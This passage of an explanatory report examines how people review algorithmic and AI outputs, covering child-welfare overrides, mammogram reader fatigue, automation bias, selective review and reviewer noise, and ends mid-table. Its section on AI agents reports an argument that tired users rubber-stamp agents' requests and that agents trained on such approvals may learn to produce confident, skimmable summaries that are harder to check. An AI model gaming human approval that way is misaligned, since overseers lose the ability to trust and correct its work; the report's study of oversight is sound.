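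Screeners did less well when the score was too high. In the middle of the scale, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they overrode the mistaken label 43% of the time. What the caller said may have justified some of the investigations in mislabeled cases.

Screeners could hear the allegation and look up the family's records, which were still correct. They also had experience making these decisions without a score, which newer staff may lack. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

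Screeners who read the file carefully and paid little attention to the score would have produced much the same pattern, so these results don't show that they recognised the scores as wrong. They didn't ignore the tool completely, though, because the share of families qualifying for the mandatory label who were investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. The reference standard was only the score that a working tool would have given, so a screener could match it perfectly and still miss a child in danger.

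### Overrides and racial disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares Allegheny screeners' decisions with the results of following the tool alone. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. Screeners using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, which cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 9.

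The county replied that its own analysts used different data, with fewer errors in identifying individual children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the county's data. The table shows the share of children investigated in that data.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
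|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held up, but the gap was almost as small before the county had the tool. Overrides seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap, rather than narrowing the existing one. Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating far more families than the screeners did, so some of the larger gap under that rule may come from where the researchers set the cut-off.

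In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%, but the order reversed in the county's data, where the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now say they can't tell which was more accurate.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that the county introduced the tool to help screeners but gave them the extra job of offsetting its bias. Grimon and Mills, however, cite two before-and-after evaluations, including one of the Allegheny tool, in which racial disparities fell after agencies introduced risk scores.

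Overrides can also widen disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, in Albright's earlier study of Kentucky, judges overrode the algorithm's low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. But in the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

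### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills (February 2026 version) report a trial that avoids part of the selective labels problem. It covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate, and they could see a risk score for a randomly chosen set of families. The researchers checked statewide hospital records, which show a child's injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family.

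Children in families with a visible score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A broader index of harm also improved slightly, and chance would produce that improvement a little less often.

Child welfare teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the risk score. Seeing it changed which children they investigated, but for reasons other than the score itself, since they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. Among families the teams decided not to investigate, children came to less harm when the score had been available, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising low-risk cases. Their notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. The score summarised the family's history, so it may have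 left the teams more time to think about the new allegation.

The tool's designers had left the new allegation out of the score, so the teams knew what they had to add. This resembles asking a demand planner to estimate only the effect of a promotion. Working in a group may also have helped.

The trial shows augmentation, but the evidence for synergy is weaker. State law ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. When they assumed a plausible benefit from each investigation, the teams with the tool still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

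The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, so this result needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

### What an override can serve besides accuracy

A risk score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to action. In the Colorado trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year. Another investigation might have achieved little, even if those children were at high risk.

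Sometimes the law determines whether workers investigate. Colorado requires an investigation when someone clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low risk score. If the allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, workers shouldn't investigate, however high the score.

An override can also serve individual justice, which means judging each person on their own conduct and circumstances rather than on what similar people have done. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the Allegheny research, describes a screener who considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant. An old conviction may still help predict risk across thousands of families, but that doesn't make it fair to hold it against a particular parent.

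People may also deserve a chance to be heard before an official makes a serious decision about them. A defendant might explain that they missed an earlier court date because they were in hospital. Letting judges override a score doesn't guarantee defendants that chance. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and the judge typically asked no questions.

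Accuracy scores can't show how much weight to give aims other than predicting an outcome. If a screener investigates because the law requires it and the child never enters foster care, an accuracy score based on foster care placements counts the decision as an error. Stapleton and colleagues compare this to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing". The same problem arises in sentencing, where judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime.

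Measuring the accuracy of overrides still shows how much harm they lead to. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. Most of the other aims can't justify that additional misconduct, because the law in the jurisdiction studied allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Where officials do have several aims, an agency could ask them to record the reason for each override. It could then measure the accuracy of overrides based on risk, and have a lawyer check those based on a legal duty.

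## Fatigue in long runs of review: breast screening and AI agents

Many reviewers, including bail judges, work through long runs of similar cases. People tend to blame their misses on fatigue, a word that covers several problems with different remedies. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an undercover test in which airport baggage screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. That miss rate could mean that the screeners were tired, that they had stopped expecting weapons because real ones are so rare, or that they had got used to letting bags through because the earlier ones were fine.

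### Three problems that people call fatigue

*Falling attention*, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, means that a person detects less the longer they work without a break. *Rarity* is a problem because people tend to miss things they seldom see, even when they aren't tired. *Habitual approval* means accepting an output without properly checking it because earlier ones from the same source were good. It is a form of automation bias that grows with experience of the AI.

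| Problem | When people should miss more | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Falling attention | Late in a session | A break |
| Rarity | Whenever faults are a small share of the cases | More frequent faults, including planted ones |
| Habitual approval | After a run of good outputs from one source | Making a judgment before seeing the AI's |

An organisation could test for falling attention by planting the same errors early in some sessions and late in others. The effects of rare errors and habitual approval are harder to separate, because when an AI is nearly always right, errors are rare and reviewers also come to trust it. A test could keep the share of errors the same and change only what reviewers believe about the source, as in the experiment where Greek teachers corrected a harsh grade less if they thought an AI had given it.

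### Reading mammograms in the opposite order

The idea that attention fades after about half an hour goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. In the experiments that followed, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps, and also did worse after 30 minutes. Safety rules still reflect these findings. For example, airport baggage screeners are required to take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

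In the English breast screening programme, two readers each examine a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches, typically of about 35 women. If both readers follow the same order and their attention falls as they go, both will be least alert for the same women at the end. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which one reader goes through the batch backwards.

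The trial ran for up to a year at each of 46 screening centres and covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to work in the same order or in opposite orders. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when working in opposite orders and 0.87% when working in the same order, a difference well within chance. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The plausible range for the difference, from 0.02 points fewer to 0.04 points more, excludes a gain that large.

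The two readers also disagreed no more often when they worked in opposite orders (3.43%) than when they worked in the same order (3.48%). They should have disagreed more often if one was alert while the other was tired. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden some disagreement. But reversing the order also made no difference to detection at the 16 centres that concealed the first decision.

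The remedy seems to have failed because a single reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first. Readers wanted to recall 6.4% of the women who came first in a batch, but only 4.6% of those who came 40th. Since detection held steady, the fall came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but a steady trend across more than a million readings is unlikely to be due to chance.

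### Two hours without a break

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so readers might have finished before their attention began to fall. In the 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used data from the same trial to follow readers who read several batches in a row. They counted how many women's mammograms each reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. The recall rates in the table are adjusted for the women's ages and screening history, so they differ from the 2016 figures.

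| Position since the last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

Most readers took more than two hours to review 200 women's mammograms. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 needless recalls.

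In half of the trial the two readers read the cases in opposite orders, and the recall rate fell for both, so easier cases towards the end can't explain the trend. The rate also fell when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so the trend wasn't caused by quick, confident readers choosing longer sessions.

Cancer detection didn't change significantly, but it may still have fallen. The researchers' estimate is equivalent to a fall of roughly 4% in the odds of detecting a cancer over 100 women, with a plausible range from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. In an observational study of 610,104 women in Norway's programme, detection fell by a statistically significant 5% over the first 100 cases, so the two countries' results are more compatible than the difference in significance suggests. In Norway, false recalls also fell by 10 per 1,000 women while detected cancers fell by 0.2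 per 1,000, so readers avoided about 50 false alarms for every cancer they no longer detected.

When readers recall fewer women, their ability to tell cancer from normal tissue can have changed, or they can have raised their threshold, meaning how suspicious a mammogram must look before they act. Readers with a higher threshold raise fewer false alarms but tend to miss more cancers, just as a more reluctant reviewer of AI outputs would make fewer unnecessary corrections but also fix fewer errors. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the threshold rose in both England and Norway while ability stayed the same. English readers may start out recalling women with very slight signs, few of whom have cancer, so they would miss few additional cancers by raising their threshold. Norwegian readers may start closer to the point where a higher threshold leads to missed cancers.

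A break partly reset the threshold for recall. Readers began by recalling about 5% of women after a break of at least eight hours, and 4.7% across all breaks of 20 minutes or more. Forcing these readers to take more breaks would therefore probably cause more false alarms and find few, if any, extra cancers. The researchers recommend letting readers decide when to stop.

These readers have advantages that many reviewers of AI outputs lack. They must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and the programme audits their performance. They set their own pace, and a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as they want, whereas a radar signal soon disappears. In one study, 22 baggage screeners who also controlled their own timing showed little sign of falling attention until the workload became high. The mammogram readers had no AI suggestions to accept, so the trial can't show whether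 reviewers approve more out of habit as a session goes on.

### When faults are rare

About 1% of the women in the English data had cancer, counting those diagnosed within three years. When cancer is this rare, a reader should need stronger evidence before recalling a woman. Suppose a faint mark is ten times as common in women with cancer as in those without. In a test set where half the women have cancer, a woman with the mark has a 91% chance of having it. In ordinary screening, where 1% have cancer, her chance is about 9%. A reader who recalls women with this mark in the test but not in the clinic may be weighing the evidence correctly both times.

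Rarity does more harm if it also makes people stop looking sooner. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues draw on a model of visual search in which people who seldom find a target demand stronger evidence and give up searching sooner, although they can recognise a target as well as before. The researchers suggest that something similar happens within a session, which would explain why the English readers became faster and more reluctant to recall women.

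If they are right, a long run of normal cases could make people miss more late in a session, even if they aren't tired. Planting errors early and late wouldn't separate this effect from fatigue. An organisation would also need to compare sessions with many faults to equally long sessions with few.

The problem grows as an AI improves, because a reviewer who sees one error in every 20 outputs gets regular practice at finding them, while one who sees one in every 1,000 gets almost none. Airports routinely add simulated weapons to the images that baggage screeners see, which lets managers measure detection and also exposes screeners to weapons more often.

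### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

Fatigue and the rarity of errors can explain little of the results of a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because the session was fairly short and errors were common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

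The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The third combines them to give accuracy over the last 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right on 70% of those mammograms, so the less experienced radiologists would have been more accurate if they had accepted every one, and the most experienced gained almost no accuracy by using their own judgment. All three groups rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, and experience mainly affected how often they noticed the wrong ones.

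The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate, which would account for part of the gap. The experiment also can't show that the ten good suggestions caused the trust, because every radiologist saw them first. In the emissions experiment, early wrong suggestions made no clear difference to later checking. Dratsch's results are therefore strong evidence of automation bias, but weaker evidence that a good track record produces it.

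A smaller experiment avoids the problem of harder cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes wrongly flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience seems to help in both studies. But the aneurysm study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune, and in Dratsch's experiment experts still went wrong on more than half of the bad suggestions.

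### One reader or two in the Swedish trial

In ordinary screening, an AI can also change how many people read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to ScienceBlog, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

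*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also gives the detection rates below, puts the measured reduction at 44.2%. *Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers that screening found, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

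| Measure | AI and one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the new arrangement wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The result meets that test but doesn't establish a reduction.

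The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. About two thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest came from the uncertain fall in interval cancers. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, and detecting them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. This is less of a concern here because sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue.

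The trial shows that an arrangement with little more than half the readings did at least as well as the old one. It can't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because every examination went to at least one radiologist, leaving no AI-only group for comparison. It also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the highlighting, and it didn't test fatigue. Fewer readings may have left the radiologists fresher, but the English results give little reason to expect that this would help them find more cancers. The sorting also makes cancer even rarer among the examinations that a single radiologist reads, which could make cancers easier to miss. The interval cancers show no sign of such harm, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect.

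Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did examine AI reading alone. AuntMinnie reports that of 269 cancers, two radiologists found 250, one radiologist plus AI found 261, and AI alone found 246. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore found 15 more cancers. But AI alone would have produced 768 false positives per 100,000 women, compared with 1,382 for two radiologists. Whether radiologists improve on the AI in this trial depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable to find one more cancer. The 269 cancers are only those that the AI or a radiologist flagged, so the figures leave out any that they all missed.

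### Approving an AI agent's requests

An *AI agent* carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and testing it. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people can't review these requests well for long under current designs.

In their argument, the user wants to finish a task but must also supervise the agent doing it. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps interrupting with requests. After enough requests, the user stops paying close attention to what they approve. Their term for this is approval fatigue. The user also does less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. Developers may then treat approvals as a sign of success when they train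 the next version. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the next agent may learn to produce more of them.

The steps are all plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. For the loss of attention, Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts and a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues. In that study, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The last step, in which training on careless approvals makes agents harder to check, is a warning about what could happen. Mitchell and colleagues give no measured approval rates, review times or counts of missed errors for people supervising agents. They also use "approval fatigue" to cover long sessions, rare faults and trust in a system that usually works, which call for different remedies.

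*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) gives a figure for a simpler kind of handover. In a project by Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi, human tutors checked AI-written messages before students saw them, and more than three quarters of the messages needed no major revision. Like a low edit rate, that figure can't show how closely the tutors checked. The nearest measurement of missed errors comes from the simulation with faulty draft replies to patients, but it was too short for a long run of good drafts to explain why the doctors missed so many errors.

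*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. This could go wrong if an organisation measures reliability by the approval rate. A user who approves everything out of habit would make the agent look reliable, and the organisation would then check it even less.

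### Signs that a reviewer has stopped checking

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs managers could watch for. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or the reviewer may disagree with the agent less often or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Managers could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

The English mammogram readers show why the first two signs can mislead. Over a run of 200 women's mammograms, their time per case fell by a quarter and their recall rate by 30%, but they found about as many cancers and raised fewer false alarms. A manager watching only reading time and recall rate would have concluded that they had stopped paying attention. In Norway, the same two signs accompanied a small drop in cancer detection. As with the radiologists who came to reject fewer blood-clot flags, efficiency can be distinguished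 from carelessness only by checking the decisions against known answers.

Planted errors provide that check, but a handful of them can't show whether one reviewer is getting worse. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Planting can also raise the detection rate. If an agent makes one harmful request in 1,000 and the organisation plants one in every 50, reviewers meet harmful requests about 21 times as often as before, and will probably catch a larger share of them. This is useful if the planting continues, but a short trial would overestimate the share they catch in ordinary work.

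The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list also suit different problems. Enforced breaks and moving people between tasks might restore falling attention, though breaks seem to have done little for detection among the English readers. Asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation is a better remedy for habitual approval. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves an output shouldn't benefit from its approval. Most people who use an agent don't meet that condition, since they want the task finished. Mammogram readers have no similar incentive to let a case through, which is another reason not to assume that users of agents will stay as accurate.

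### Tedious work with little visible effect

Oversight can feel exhausting even when there isn't much of it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a German university's statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students had an AI learning assistant. Alongside their teaching, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it had behaved.

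The tutors called the work "tiring", "boring" and "tedious", and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Five conversations a week is not a long run, so time on task probably didn't cause their fatigue. They complained that the conversations were repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The comments changed nothing for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first.

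In week nine, the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions. They also let tutors choose which conversations to review and let them share interesting ones with each other. The tutors liked both features and became clearer about the purpose of the work, but they still found it repetitive and doubted that their comments mattered. They had only about three weeks with the changes, and a busy end of term may have affected how they felt.

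Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether the tutors' comments were right, so the study can't show that boredom made anyone less accurate. It does hint at reviewer noise. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Several said that nobody had told them how the assistant should behave. An agreed standard might fix that kind of inconsistency, which wouldn't go away with rest.

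Some people now call the strain of supervising AI "AI brain fry". Sandle (2026), in *AI brain fry*, describes it as cognitive fatigue and information overload among employees who oversee increasingly capable systems. Like the tutors' comments, such reports show how people feel, which matters for their health and for whether they stay in the job, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. For example, the doctors who missed errors in drafted replies mostly felt the drafts had reduced their mental workload. To find out whether tired reviewers miss more errors, an organisation could plant errors in review sessions and ask reviewers in those sessions how tired they feel.

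## Choosing which outputs a person should review

Selective review spares reviewers a long run of cases by sending them only some of the AI's outputs. Someone has to choose which ones. The obvious candidates are those the AI is least sure about, but an organisation still has to decide how unsure the AI must be before a person reviews its output.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to find that point and tests it on fact-checking. The figures here come from the August 2026 version.

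### Comparing the person with the AI at each level of confidence

In this method, the AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. The probabilities must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 are true. An organisation can calibrate an AI's scores using past cases. If only 60% of the statements that scored 0.9 were true, it replaces 0.9 with 0.6.

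An AI deciding alone labels a statement true when x is above 50% and false when x is below 50%, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x.

V(x) is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing x. The organisation lets the AI decide wherever the AI's accuracy is higher than V(x), and sends everything else to a person. It doesn't need a theory of how people think, because V(x) measures only how often they are right, whether they look the statement up, copy the AI or ignore it.

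The table applies this rule to three of the values that the researchers estimated.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People would get about 7 more right than the AI on 100 statements with a probability of 57%, but about 3 fewer on 100 statements with a probability of 24%.

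Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. The rule assigns some statements to the AI only because real people reject its good advice too often.

### What happened in the fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

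People were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3%. Although these averages are similar, the results differed greatly depending on the AI's probability. When it was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. The rule therefore sends people only the statements with probabilities between 33% and 69%, a little under half of the total.

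In September 2024, the researchers tested this rule and several alternatives on 2,000 new participants.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% |
| AI judges what it is confident about, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
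| AI judges what it is confident about, people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability (augmentation) made them more accurate, but they still didn't beat the AI. Giving people the uncertain statements and the AI the rest was more accurate than either alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they were given added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The chest X-ray experiment also supported giving most cases to either the person or the AI alone.

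The researchers also tried showing people only three levels of probability, like a traffic light. Accuracy was 72.5%, about the same as when people saw exact probabilities for every statement. An organisation that wants to show reviewers the AI's confidence may therefore not need to give exact probabilities.

People underused the AI mainly because they were too sure of themselves. In the July data, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the low weight people gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Telling people to trust the AI more might therefore not fix the main problem. Showing them their mistakes may not be enough either, since they saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident.

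People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. This had little effect on the quality of their own evidence overall. It did more harm when the AI was confident that a statement was false, but under the rule people wouldn't see those statements.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Its predictions for all five arrangements that included people were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI's probability. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also fairly easy for people. The assumption is riskier when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, such as when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray. In that case, an organisation should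 test the rule before relying on it.

### A better AI leaves less for people to add

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. They kept their estimate of V(x) and changed only the AI's probabilities, so the result is a prediction rather than a finding from a new experiment with people.

Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people judged every statement after seeing Sol's probabilities, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Under the rule, people would judge 13.9% of statements and accuracy would reach 86.7%. That is roughly one extra correct answer for every 40 statements a person judges, compared with one for every 20 with GPT-4o. At about 45 seconds per statement, each extra correct answer with Sol would take a person about half an hour.

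Flawed reference answers are also becoming a problem. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that sample is typical, most of the remaining "errors" are due to the reference answers rather than the AI.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether half an hour is too much to pay depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Review is worth buying when

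errors removed × harm of each error > cost of reviewers' time + cost of delay

Any errors that reviewers add count against the left-hand side, at whatever harm they do.

Suppose an AI approves 10,000 supplier invoices, of which 20 are fraudulent and would cost the company $4,000 each. A reviewer paid $45 an hour spends two minutes on each invoice, and the delay costs another 50 cents per invoice. The reviewer catches 60% of the frauds but wrongly holds up 1% of the genuine invoices, at a cost of $20 each. The company's risk score places 16 of the 20 frauds among the riskiest 1,000 invoices.

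| | Review all 10,000 | Review the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevented | $48,000 | $38,400 |
| Cost of holding genuine invoices | $2,000 | $200 |
| Reviewer's time | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Delay | $5,000 | $500 |
| Net gain | $26,000 | $36,200 |

Reviewing every invoice lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 98.9%, because the reviewer stops 12 frauds but holds up about 100 genuine invoices. It still saves money, since a fraud costs 200 times as much as a needless phone call to a supplier. Reviewing only the riskiest invoices saves more, because checking the other 9,000 would cost $19,800 and prevent only another $9,600 of fraud.

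The 60% catch rate may be optimistic for a reviewer who sees one fraud in every 500 invoices, because people tend to miss things that are rare. If the reviewer caught less than about 28% of the frauds, reviewing every invoice would lose money. Among the riskiest 1,000 invoices, about one in 60 is fraudulent, which gives the reviewer more practice at spotting fraud.

### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

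*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies similar reasoning to SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of those benefits. To get below 6%, a state can have experienced staff check cases before paying benefits.

The study is a simulation based on government audit records that show where real payment errors occurred. No AI read any case files and no staff reviewed them, so Chohlas-Wood assumed how well the AI and the staff would perform.

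In one version, a statistical model picks out the cases most likely to contain an error. Staff search chosen parts of each case, such as income or housing costs. Searching each part takes 10 minutes, and staff have a 50% chance of repairing any errors in it. In another version, an AI reads every file and flags specific problems. It catches 80% of the errors visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are real errors. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and staff repair 80% of the real errors flagged.

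On these assumptions, each flag leads to 0.64 repairs on average (0.8 × 0.8), so a repair takes about 8 minutes of checking. Without flags, staff would need 200 minutes per repair if one part in ten contained an error.

Of the 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6%, 25 could get below it with the risk model alone and 19 with AI flags alone. Flags alone often weren't enough because an AI can't find income that an applicant never reported. With a combined approach, in which staff check all the flags and then search the riskiest cases without flags, 26 could get below 6%. Where both the risk model alone and the combined approach succeeded, the risk model alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

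Changing the flagging or repair rate changes how many states succeed:

| Assumption changed | Flags alone | Flags and risk model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Staff repair 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Staff repair all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |

With flags alone, a missed flag and a failed repair are equally harmful. In the combined approach, a failed repair is worse, because staff may later search a case the AI didn't flag, but they don't search a flagged case any further. Organisations that use flags should therefore be careful about treating a flagged case as fully checked.

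The cost advantage depends heavily on how well people search without flags. When Chohlas-Wood raised people's repair rate from 50% to 80%, the risk model alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combined approach, down from seven times. The higher rate also brought all 27 states below 6%.

Some of the simulation's assumptions favor review. Staff never turn a correct payment into a wrong one, so a false flag only takes time to dismiss. The cost estimates exclude building the AI and any delay to households waiting for food benefits. A state could use the formulas, but it would need to measure its own flagging and repair rates before using the results to plan a budget.

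### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer can reduce reviewer noise if the two people's errors are different. Suppose k reviewers each correct the same number and the organisation averages their answers. Each reviewer's noise has variance s², and c is the correlation between any two reviewers' noise. The variance of the average is

s² × (c + (1 − c) / k)

Suppose each reviewer's noise has variance s², and the correlation between any two reviewers' noise is c. Averaging two reviewers' judgments halves the variance if their noise is independent (c = 0) but doesn't reduce it if their noise is identical (c = 1). For values of c in between, adding more reviewers lowers the variance, but never below s² × c.

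In the earlier numerical example, a reviewer removed 30% of the AI's error and added noise with a variance of 25. When the AI's mean squared error was 25, averaging the corrections of two independent reviewers lowered it slightly, to 24.75. If the correlation between their noise is 0.6, the variance of their average noise is 20 instead of 12.5, and the mean squared error after review is 32.25. Even with an unlimited number of such reviewers, it would be 27.25, which is still worse than the AI alone.

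Reviewers' errors can become more correlated when they all see the same AI draft. If the draft highlights an irrelevant detail, it may mislead every reviewer in the same way. Averaging the reviewers' answers can't remove an AI error that all of them leave in the draft, as happened with the 13 physicians' outlines. To get the full benefit of a second reviewer, an organisation should have that person work without seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's answer.

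For yes-or-no outputs, the benefit depends on how the organisation combines the two decisions. Take the earlier reviewer who repaired 60% of errors and spoiled 5% of right answers, and who lowered a 98% accurate AI to 94.3%. Suppose a second reviewer has the same rates and makes independent mistakes:

| Who can change the AI's answer | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
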